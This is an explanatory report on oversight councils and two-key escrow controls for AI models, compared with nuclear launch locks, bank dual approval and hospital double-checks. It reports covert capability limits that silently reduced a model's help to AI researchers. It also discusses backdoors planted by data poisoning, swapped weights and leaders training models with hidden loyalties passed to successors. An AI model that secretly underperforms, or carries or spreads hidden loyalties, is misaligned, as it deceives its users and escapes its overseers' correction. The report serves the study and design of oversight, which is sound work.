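# Custodial oversight councils and two-key escrow controls for AI systems

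## What the two controls are and which changes to an AI system they would govern

A custodial oversight council is a body that does not run an AI system but must consent, or supply its key, before certain changes can be made to the system. In two-key escrow, a second party holds something needed to make a change, usually a cryptographic key, and may release it only on agreed conditions. Both controls are meant to prevent unilateral change, in which one person or organisation can change the system without anyone else's consent.

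Neither name is a settled term. They cover a family of arrangements that have older names in other fields. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the basic rule "dual authorization", or two-person control, in the security catalogue that G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces. The payment-card industry uses the term "dual control", under which no single person may access or use a key, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's glossary entry *dual control*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "multiparty control" for a speculative scheme in which chips would start a risky training run only after every party had signed it cryptographically. "AI council" already has a different, common meaning in business. Microsoft (2024) uses it for a company committee that reviews and approves AI projects from the company's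 own business units.

Dual approval requires a second authorised person to agree before an act. The rule may rest on procedure alone, in which case an employee who ignores it can still make the change. Two-key control adds a physical or cryptographic lock, as with the launch keys of nuclear forces, so that an employee who ignores the rule cannot make the change. Anyone with a key, or with one share of a divided key, is a key holder. Where there are several key holders, the arrangement sets a quorum, meaning that some number k of the n holders must agree. NIST's *split knowledge* entry defines a scheme in which anyone with fewer than k shares learns nothing about the key except possibly its length.

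Two keys help only if one holder can fail without the other. In a common-cause failure, one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once, such as a single order to two key holders who report to the same executive. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty of approval to make collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of requiring two approvals when a response must be immediate. An emergency override addresses that danger by allowing action without the usual consents when waiting would be dangerous.

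### Advising, vetoing, holding a key, stopping

People who propose "oversight" of AI may mean any of four powers, and a body can have one without the others.

An advisory body gives an opinion that the developer may ignore. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* cites Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leadership, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram bind the company. A custodial council's veto would also bind the developer, but its power over changes to a model would be much greater than the Meta board's power over posts. The veto would rest on a charter, a contract or a law, so the developer's engineers would still be technically able to make a vetoed change, and the council would have to seek a remedy afterwards.

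Holding a key takes that ability away. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the closest design, "model locking". During training, chips would encrypt the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers could train and test the model, but nobody could run it outside authorised environments until an oversight body granted a decryption key. The paper concedes that this does not address misuse inside the developer after training, and recommends pairing it with other controls.

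Stopping a running system is a separate power, and governments already have some of it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those inside the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after talks with the government (Fortune, 2026). An order like this stops the use of a model but doesn't give the government a say over what the developer does to the weights in the meantime.

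The powers differ most clearly when the overseers do nothing. If the council holds a key, the new model stays locked until the council acts, whereas if it can only stop a system, the system keeps running, altered or not. If the council has a veto, the outcome depends on whether the rules count silence as consent.

### The layers at which a system can change

An AI model learns its behaviour from data, whereas a conventional program follows rules its programmers wrote. A deployed product then adds instructions and filters to the model, so someone can change what users get by retraining the model or by editing the instructions or filters.

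| Layer | Who can usually change it | How soon behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward (the examples a model learns from, and the scores that reinforce some answers over others) | Training staff; for public web data, also outsiders | After the next training run |
| Model weights | Staff with write access to the stored model or the servers | At once if a replacement is ready, otherwise after training |
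| Specification (the document setting out how the model should behave, also called a model spec or constitution) | Company leadership and the staff who draft it | After retraining |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text) | Engineers who run the product | At once |
| Safeguards (filters, monitoring and trained refusals) | Safety and product staff | At once for filters, after retraining for refusals |
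| Release and access | Company leadership; governments, by order | At once |

Consent controls work poorly for some of these layers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with AI systems, points out that outsiders can poison the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by placing text where the developer will collect it. It cites work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A council cannot refuse a change that nobody has proposed to it, so only data filters and audits help here. Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's conduct, relies mostly on private data, so an attacker generally needs inside access, and rules about who must agree to a change are more useful.

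Crude damage to the weights is easy to spot because developers save copies throughout training and record how well each performs. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about a swap, in which someone trains a poisoned version separately and replaces the legitimate one with it. Their preferred defence is a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the weights, which won't match the approved version's checksum if the weights differ.

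A new specification, by contrast, has no effect on a model until the developer uses it in training. Rules for disclosing specifications are further developed than rules requiring consent to them. The European Union's AI Code of Practice, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), commits signatories to report the principles a model should follow, how it should rank competing instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. Readers of these reports learn what the developer intends but gain no power to refuse it.

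Most system prompts are not public. Of the eight developers the institute compared in November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published theirs, and Anthropic's covered its own apps but not the interface through which other businesses use its models.

Tightening safeguards can cause problems, as can loosening them. In June 2026 Anthropic had to back down over limits on Fable 5 that silently reduced what the model would do for AI researchers and developers. Critics called the limits "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A council with authority only over loosening safeguards would have had no say in the decision to impose them.

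### Grok, February and May 2025

The two best-known unilateral changes were edits to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users of the social network X found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company reversed it after users complained. Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved and that the system was "working as it should", since users could read the prompts. His defence has some merit because outsiders did catch the edit, but they did so only after it had gone live, and nothing had stopped one person from making it.

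The second change came at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim close to ones Musk has often made, when asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show, and it raised the same subject. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these repeated nearly identical points. Nearly two days after the edit, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee and said that its code review process had been "circumvented" (Newsday, 2025).

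xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on the software site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed (Kachwala, 2025, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*).

By xAI's account, the employee in February acted without asking anyone, while in May someone bypassed an existing review process, which two-key control, unlike dual approval, is meant to prevent. There is little evidence beyond that account. The company did not name the employee in either case, and outsiders cannot tell who else knew. Its promises also did not give anyone outside xAI the power to refuse a change. Even its publication of prompts was incomplete. In July 2025 xAI attributed a run of antisemitic output partly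 to a sentence in the system prompt, but the software developer Simon Willison found that the published prompt history had never contained that sentence. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates.

### Leaders who make AI loyal to themselves

An employee who edits a prompt at night is a fairly small danger, and colleagues can undo the damage by morning. The people in charge are a larger worry. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse an order, and throughout history this has limited what rulers could do. AI systems would remove that limit if they could replace those people and obeyed one person.

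Such loyalty could be open. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore follow dangerous but legal instructions, including one to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty. A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. It could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build, and some of their descendants could end up in military equipment. Exclusive access makes this easier, because a leader with far better AI than the auditors have can hide things they cannot find.

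The argument applies to AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as cyber offence and strategic planning. Forethought granted in April 2025 that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system would have been very hard to do unnoticed at that time, because it took a great deal of technical work that many people would have witnessed. If AI automated that research, those witnesses would no longer be there. Whether the danger then becomes acute depends largely on whether detection methods keep up with concealment methods, which Forethought leaves open.

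Banerjee and Aarne share the worry but consider insiders only moderately likely attackers, and foreign states the most likely. Among insiders they single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They also include junior engineers, who work directly on training and attract less attention. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading companies have acknowledged that their current security cannot stop sophisticated insiders. The ranking of attackers affects the choice of control, because a developer mainly needs stronger security to keep out a foreign intelligence service, but needs someone its chief executive cannot overrule if the threat is the chief executive.

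Forethought wants security that holds against the most senior staff. Its suggestions include requiring several people to approve access to models without guardrails, giving different teams control of different stages of development, and storing fingerprints of the finished weights in several safe places. It acknowledges that technical staff routinely fine-tune models (train them a little further) in their research, and that any such run could produce a model that violates the specification. Asking for outside consent each time would nearly halt the research.

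Forethought responds to the objection that a leader strong enough to stage a coup could abolish the safeguards first. It says that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a developer and a government, can't be removed without the other party's agreement. It adds that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards would deter some of them. The first point is a reason to prefer consent from outside the organisation to internal rules, which the same leader could rewrite.

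### A specification change at one developer

Suppose a developer has a model in public use, with a specification that ranks instructions from the company, business customers and ordinary users. The chief executive wants to change the specification to give the company's instructions more weight, and to retrain the model to match. The reason may be innocent, such as customers complaining that conflicting instructions produce erratic answers. But the edit is also a small step towards the open loyalty that Forethought describes, and an outsider could not tell whether that was the motive.

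The chief executive, a safety officer employed by the company, and an outside council of five could have a say. Staff first rewrite the document and prepare data and rewards to match. A training run then produces new weights, and engineers finally load these onto the servers in place of the old ones.

If the chief executive can approve the change alone, it is unilateral. Requiring the safety officer's signature as well makes it dual approval, although the officer may owe the job to the chief executive, and an engineer with access to the servers could load the weights without any signature. The council might comment on the draft, veto it, hold a key that the servers need to run the new weights, or be able to order the model withdrawn after release. How many of the five members must agree is a separate choice.

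If the council approves only the new wording, training may still teach the model something the wording does not contain, by accident or by design. Requiring the council's key at the last step, before the weights are deployed, gives it more control. For that to work, someone the council trusts must have tested those weights and recorded their fingerprint, so that the servers load what the council approved. Even then, a chief executive whose change was refused could write the same preference into the system prompt without retraining the model, so the council's remit would have to include the prompt. If it included every edit, the five outsiders would spend their time approving corrected dates and spelling, so someone other than the chief executive should decide which edits need approval.

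## How nuclear forces prevent one person from acting alone

The launch keys of nuclear missiles are the best-known example of two-key control. In the United States, they prevent a missile officer from launching alone, but they don't prevent a president from ordering a launch alone. U.S. nuclear forces also rely on dual approval, which several crews in succession skipped in 2007.

### A Minuteman launch, step by step

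The Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, sits in an underground silo, and two officers operate it from a separate launch control centre. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* reconstructs the launch sequence at Delta One, a former centre that controlled ten silos.

Only the president can order a launch. The order reaches the two-officer crew as a coded message over a loudspeaker. Both officers compare its code with the one in a sealed envelope, called an authenticator, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock, so neither can get the envelope alone. If the codes match, they take two launch keys from a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel, and each officer puts one into a console. They strap themselves into their chairs, and the commander calls out a series of letters and digits while the deputy repeats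 each one.

The missile also needs an enabling code. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, quotes an officer who compares this step to cocking a pistol. The two officers then turn their keys at the same time. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot reach both.

Even then the missile does not launch, because the two officers have sent only one launch vote and the missile needs a second from another crew, either in a different launch centre or in an airborne command post. An officer who wanted to launch without orders would have to persuade both a colleague in the same room and another crew elsewhere.

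No single crew can launch the missiles or prevent an authorised launch. If one centre tries to block an authorised launch, several others can override it, and an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if every ground crew has been compromised.

The crew checks whether the launch order is genuine but has no say in whether it is wise. According to Wiese, the Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people with access to nuclear weapons, excludes those who might launch without orders and those who might not turn their keys when ordered.

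### Locks inside the weapon

The United States uses permissive action links, or PALs, to protect a warhead even after someone has taken it off its missile, which launch keys cannot do. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines a PAL as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) distinguishes PALs from "use control systems", which govern the missile that carries the weapon. A PAL sits inside the weapon's own tamper-resistant barrier, so a thief who detached the warhead from the missile and its use control system would still face the PAL.

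The United States built PALs mainly because it kept nuclear weapons in other countries. Before it had PALs, an American inspection team found nuclear-armed aircraft on alert in West Germany and Turkey with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The team asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

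In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks also let the army place weapons near the East German border, because an invader who captured them would not have the codes. A desperate junior officer wouldn't have the codes either. Senior generals still resisted. According to *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post on a cryptography mailing list, they took Kennedy's order as a sign that he distrusted the military.

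Some early locks had a combination that two people could share, each knowing half. Later PALs take codes of up to twelve digits. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

The two-person rule, by contrast, is a form of dual approval. The Department of Defense requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice the other doing something wrong. The rule fails if the two agree to break it. In this respect a PAL is more like escrow, because a higher authority keeps the code until it authorises use, and the people at the weapon cannot arm it without the code even if they all agree.

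Some weapons could be used only with the consent of two governments. In 1963 Canada accepted American warheads for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles under dual-key control, so that neither country could use them alone. Of these arrangements, this one is most like a custodial council, because the second key holder did not answer to the first.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it to and never work otherwise. According to War on the Rocks, the political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these demands the "always/never" dilemma.

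Engineers can largely meet both demands when the danger is an accident. The Department of Defense requires that the chance of a nuclear detonation in a credible accident be no more than one in a million. Designers meet this with "strong links", switches that respond only to a particular signal. One strong link reduces the chance to about one in a thousand, so two independent links reduce it to about one in a million. This holds only if no single flaw can defeat both, so one link responds to a pattern that an operator enters and the other to a pattern from sensors that recognise the weapon's flight path. An earlier design came close to failing in 1961, when a B-52 bomber crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the impact triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its bombs.

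The tradeoff is harder when people hold the keys. Suppose, for illustration, that each key holder has a 1 percent chance of turning a key without a valid order and a 5 percent chance of not turning it after a valid one, because of death, a broken radio link or refusal. If the holders act independently and all must turn their keys, the figures are as follows.

| Keys required | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance that a valid order fails |
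|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 5% |
| Two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

Each added key makes a wrongful launch a hundred times less likely but adds nearly five percentage points to the chance that an authorised launch fails. The Minuteman system reduces this risk of failure by accepting the second vote from any other crew, so losing one launch centre does not block a launch.

Commanders who care most that weapons always work when ordered have reason to weaken the locks. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, set the Minuteman launch codes to eight zeros because it feared that the real codes would be unavailable in a war. He said the zeros remained until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, but this does not quite contradict Blair's account of how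 the locks were set in peacetime. Bellovin thought Blair had confused PALs with use control systems, but the zeros did not surprise him because the Pentagon worried a great deal about locks that might prevent a legitimate launch. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) argues for disabling the missiles with a safety switch that every silo already has. Maintenance crews turn the switch with a key so that the missile's motor cannot ignite while they are inside. Turning it in all 450 silos would prevent a mistaken launch, but crews would have to travel to the silos, which are at least three miles apart, to make the missiles usable again.

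A lock that needs a code from outside is riskier on a submarine, which may lose contact with its government. The US Navy's submarines went without one for decades and relied on procedures that involved most of the crew. Today the captain and the executive officer must both agree that an order is valid, and the order comes with the combination to a safe that holds one of the keys. British missile submarines, by contrast, need no code from ashore, so their officers could physically launch without the prime minister. Each prime minister leaves a sealed letter on board telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The British system is more likely to work after such an attack, but it depends on the officers' discipline to prevent an unauthorised launch.

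### The president, who needs no second key

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), the US president can order a launch without the agreement of military advisers or Congress. The advisers must then transmit and carry out the order.

Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had won the Distinguished Flying Cross in Vietnam, was training as a Minuteman officer in late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president. He asked how he could be sure that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force took him off the course. When he got no satisfactory answer and asked for other duties, it moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

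At the board of inquiry, the Air Force said that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had always attached his own conditions to obeying. Hering denied this, saying he had been committed to following orders and had assumed that some check on the president must exist.

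The Air Force had a reason for its position. If each launch officer judged the president's order before obeying it, the missile force might not launch when it had to. But if launch officers can't act as a check on the president, someone closer to the president has to, and nobody has that role.

*Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, a study of American launch authority, considers requiring Congress to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. Other proposals would require the consent of a cabinet member, such as the secretary of defence. One bill, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, would leave retaliation to the president. It has no Republican cosponsors, according to *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, an open letter from Resistbot supporting the bill. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued for restraint during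 the Iran war, saying that Donald Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons indefensibly.

The main objection to requiring a second official's consent is the shortage of time. A Minuteman takes about half an hour to reach its target, and an attack by similar missiles would leave less than that for the warning, the decision and the order. If the second official was dead or out of reach, there would be no retaliation, and an enemy who knew this might be less afraid to strike. Limiting the requirement to first use answers most of this objection, because no missiles would be on their way yet. But a president who believed a false warning would see the launch as retaliation, and the requirement would not apply. A cabinet member's consent is also a weak check because the president can dismiss anyone who refuses. The safety officer in the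 earlier example, whose job depends on the chief executive, has the same problem.

### Six missiles at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 took off from Minot, an Air Force base in North Dakota, and carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles to Barksdale, another base in Louisiana. The crew did not know the warheads were aboard. According to PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007), 36 hours passed before the Air Force accounted for the missiles.

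The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of schedule. Minot was removing the warheads from its missiles and sending the missiles to Barksdale on pylons, racks that hold six each. Staff decided to send a different pylon in place of one on the schedule, and they updated the movement plan but not the crews' worksheets. The crews therefore went to collect the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

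Four groups should have noticed the armed missiles. The crew that opened the storage building was supposed to check what each missile carried, which takes about 45 minutes, but did not do it properly. The convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew were each supposed to check again, but none of them followed the procedure. To save time, convoy crews habitually hitched up the trailer during the first check. Armed and unarmed missiles look the same from outside. Minot had once marked its unarmed pylons with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. Some crews did not think "verify" on their checklists meant a physical check.

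Lewis (2007), in *An "Isolated Incident"*, reproduces the Air Force's list of errors, which also includes the munitions control centre's failure to consult a database that would have shown that the pylon was not ready. The U.S. Air Force investigation concluded that people had "either ignored or disregarded" the system of nuclear checks. The convoy crew at Barksdale finally followed the procedure and found the warheads.

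The four checks that should have prevented this were not independent, because everyone at Minot believed that the missiles were unarmed. That shared belief was a common-cause failure. If the checks had been independent and each had missed one error in ten, all four would have missed the same error only one time in ten thousand. The board accepted that the belief might explain the lapse, but it also found serious confusion about the procedures among other crews it interviewed. Inspectors had not noticed the procedures eroding. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover with serial numbers for bomber weapons, though it kept the requirement for the warheads of land-based missiles. The board wanted the requirement restored for bomber weapons.

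### Whether added safeguards can make things worse

Three years before Minot, the political scientist Scott Sagan responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gave three reasons why extra guards might reduce security. Each new guard might be an insider working for the attackers, and one insider can defeat the whole force (common-mode error). Guards may try less hard because they expect their colleagues to act (social shirking). People who feel better protected may also take greater risks (overcompensation).

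Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects were possible but noted that no public data showed their size. The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Total protection peaks at about 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn assumed instead that each additional guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. Protection then rises to about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. With a reduction of 5 percent, it rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there.

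Bunn also argued that a larger force has advantages Sagan left out. It has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks (Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule), and one traitor among twenty guards does less harm than one among five.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start by assessing the risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation is evidence that the mechanisms can work as Sagan described, but it can't show how large they are in a real force, which was Bunn's question. Experiments on double-checking come closer to measuring shirking.

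Minot looks like a case of shirking, since each crew could assume that another had done the check. It is weaker evidence that extra checks do harm, because a further check at Barksdale caught the error. The response to the incident may have gone too far. About three and a half years later, a Defense Science Board review recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units (Kristensen, *Defense Science Board*).

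### Warheads and model weights

At Minot, crews trusted a worksheet and did not look at the missiles. An AI developer can make the same mistake by approving a model on paper and loading different weights. The checksum comparison that Banerjee and Aarne recommend is equivalent to reading a serial number. Software can run it every time the model loads, so staff have no opportunity to shirk that step, though the people who approve the checksum can still be careless.

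The second launch vote is also worth copying. It comes from a different crew in a different place, so controlling one room is not enough to launch. The proposed multiparty start switch on AI chips follows the same principle.

A PAL is harder to imitate for AI because model weights, unlike a warhead, can be copied. The lock stays with the warhead, but anyone who obtains a readable copy of the weights can run or retrain the model on other machines, where the developer's keys have no effect. Encryption protects a stolen copy only as long as the thief lacks the decryption key, and the developer's servers need that key to run the model.

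Warheads also change rarely, while developers often retrain models and edit prompts. Minot's crews cut corners on a 45-minute check to save time, and engineers who needed a second approval several times a day would be under more pressure to do the same.

Nobody can recall a missile, but a developer can often undo a model update by restoring the previous weights from a saved copy. Lighter controls may therefore be enough for changes whose effects show quickly. But delay is less safe than it is with missiles, because a model waiting for consent to an update keeps serving users with whatever fault the update would have fixed, while a missile without its second vote stays in the silo.

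The biggest difference is that a missile crew confirms that an order is genuine, while a custodial council has to be able to refuse a genuine order. Council members would therefore need to ask the kind of question that ended Hering's career. A control like the missile crew's could have stopped the xAI employees who edited Grok's prompt without permission, but it would have let the same edits through if Elon Musk had ordered them.

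## Dual approval in banks, and how often a second checker catches the error

Missile crews almost never act on a real launch order, so nobody can count how often their two-person controls would fail. Banks and hospitals use dual approval every day, and both have a record of the errors that got past it.

In a bank, the person who enters a payment is the maker and the person who approves it is the checker. The maker works from a document such as an invoice or a loan agreement and types in the recipient, account, amount and date. The software queues the entry and blocks the maker from releasing it. The checker compares the entry with the document and either releases the payment or sends it back. Many banks require a third approval for large sums. The payment then goes out over a network such as SWIFT, which carries instructions between banks and authenticates the sender. Afterwards, someone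 else compares the bank's books with statements from the banks that hold its accounts, a step called reconciliation.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of national bank supervisors, listed approval of transactions above set limits among the basic controls in its 1998 framework for internal control. The committee reasoned that approval makes managers aware of a transaction and someone accountable for it. Because software enforces the maker-checker rule, it is close to two-key control, but an administrator can still undo it by giving one employee both roles.

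Separation of duties applies the same idea to a whole business. The US Government Accountability Office tells federal agencies to have different people authorise transactions, process and record them, review them, and handle the assets. In a trading firm, the front office makes the trades and the back office settles and records them. A trader who wants to hide a loss has to falsify the records. If a separate back office confirms each trade with the other party, the falsified record won't match, and the trader needs an accomplice.

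### Barings, where one man held both roles

Nick Leeson joined the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, in 1992. He was the subsidiary's general manager and head trader, and he also ran its back office. He bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and put the losses in secret accounts. His managers believed he was exploiting small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which carries little risk.

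The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, reported the official inquiry's findings on Barings to Parliament (Hansard, 1995). The bank's hidden losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. They had reached £827 million, more than twice the bank's capital, when it collapsed in February 1995.

Barings' managers in London could have stopped Leeson without knowing about the secret accounts, because they were funding his losses. They sent him money whenever he asked and did not compare his requests with any trading position. They thought the money was being lent to clients, but nobody asked why Barings would lend clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral.

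Barings' internal auditors recommended in August 1994 that Leeson stop running the back office. They also warned that losing him to a competitor would speed the erosion of the subsidiary's profits, according to The Independent. Barings did not follow the recommendation, and its outside auditor in Singapore then described the subsidiary's controls as satisfactory.

Leeson also had several managers, and none of them took responsibility for watching him. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) lists the inquiry's lessons for management, including that "clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system" and that every activity needs someone clearly responsible for it. The Reserve Bank also notes that a quarter of the gross losses arose on a single day. An annual audit is too slow for such losses, whereas a second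 approval on each request for money would have come before the money left London.

### Citibank, where three people approved the same mistake

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, whose loan it administered. It sent them nearly $900 million, most of it Citibank's own money.

Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan explained in 2021 how this happened. Citibank's loan software could not easily make the interest payment the bank wanted. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank. This required filling in three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund", but the maker filled in only "principal".

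Citibank used what it called six-eye review, with a maker, a checker and a final approver. The maker and the checker worked for a contractor in India, and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that the one field was enough, contrary to the bank's manual. The checker wrote in his email requesting final approval that the principal was going to the wash account, and the manager repeated this when approving it. The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show the amount. Everyone expected an interest payment to leave the bank, so the warning did not alert them to the error.

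Nobody at Citibank broke the approval rule, and none of the three was trying to deceive the others. All three misunderstood the screen in the same way, a common-cause failure like the one at Minot, where every crew believed that the missiles were unarmed. A fourth approver with the same misunderstanding would have approved the payment too. A display of the total about to leave the bank would probably have stopped it, because anyone can tell $7.8 million from $900 million without understanding the software.

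Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for the money back, but some lenders kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court reversed him in 2022. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

### Bangladesh Bank, where thieves had the credentials

In February 2016, thieves tried to steal as much as $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank, which kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A criminal complaint described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the theft to a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government. It alleges that the hackers used deceptive emails to enter the bank's network, reached the computers connected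 to SWIFT, and sent payment orders to New York in the bank's name.

Five transfers went through. Fortune (2016) reported that $81 million went to the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos, and $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where it was caught and returned.

The New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) said that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the payment instructions. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, later wrote that people using stolen credentials had issued the instructions, according to PYMNTS. Both statements can be true, because authentication verifies credentials without establishing who is using them. Even if a bank requires a maker and a checker for every message, an intruder who holds both sets of credentials can supply both approvals.

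Fortune (2016) reported that New York Fed staff reviewed incoming requests mainly to catch money laundering and payments to people under sanctions, and that the Fed held Bangladesh Bank and SWIFT responsible for preventing unauthorised transfers. Fed staff nevertheless asked Bangladesh Bank about the purpose of the payments on 4 and 5 February. 5 February was a Friday, part of the weekend in Bangladesh. Reviewers in New York who checked the activity manually also found it suspicious and concluded that the Fed should not carry out the flagged instructions without asking more questions, according to a Fed letter quoted in The Daily Star. Most of the $951 million never left the account. The checkers who limited the loss worked for another institution and did not rely on the compromised computers.

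After the theft, the two banks agreed that the New York Fed would carry out a SWIFT request from Dhaka only after phoning one of two or three Bangladeshi officials whose voice samples it held. A thief inside the Bangladeshi bank's network could no longer complete a payment alone. But within months the New York Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine transfers, according to Fortune (2016). Voice samples would also be weaker evidence today, since AI can imitate a voice from a recording.

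### What happens when nurses check each other

These cases are well-known failures, and banks rarely publish how many bad payments their checkers stop. The evidence from hospitals is better because researchers can observe checks on the ward and record what happens. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it.

Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies. Ten were observational and three were randomised trials, one in a simulated setting. Only three of the 13 were of good quality. Of these, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. No study measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that two checkers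 do better than one.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reported the largest direct test a year later. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in an Australian hospital. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors.

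The observers also recorded whether each check was independent or primed. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by announcing the dose and asking for confirmation. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Check performed where policy required one | Doses | Share |
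|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses therefore followed the rule almost all the time, and nearly all their checks were primed. These checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds were 29 percent lower, a significant difference. Nurses who choose to check may be more careful or may doubt the dose, so the second result doesn't prove that the check itself prevented errors.

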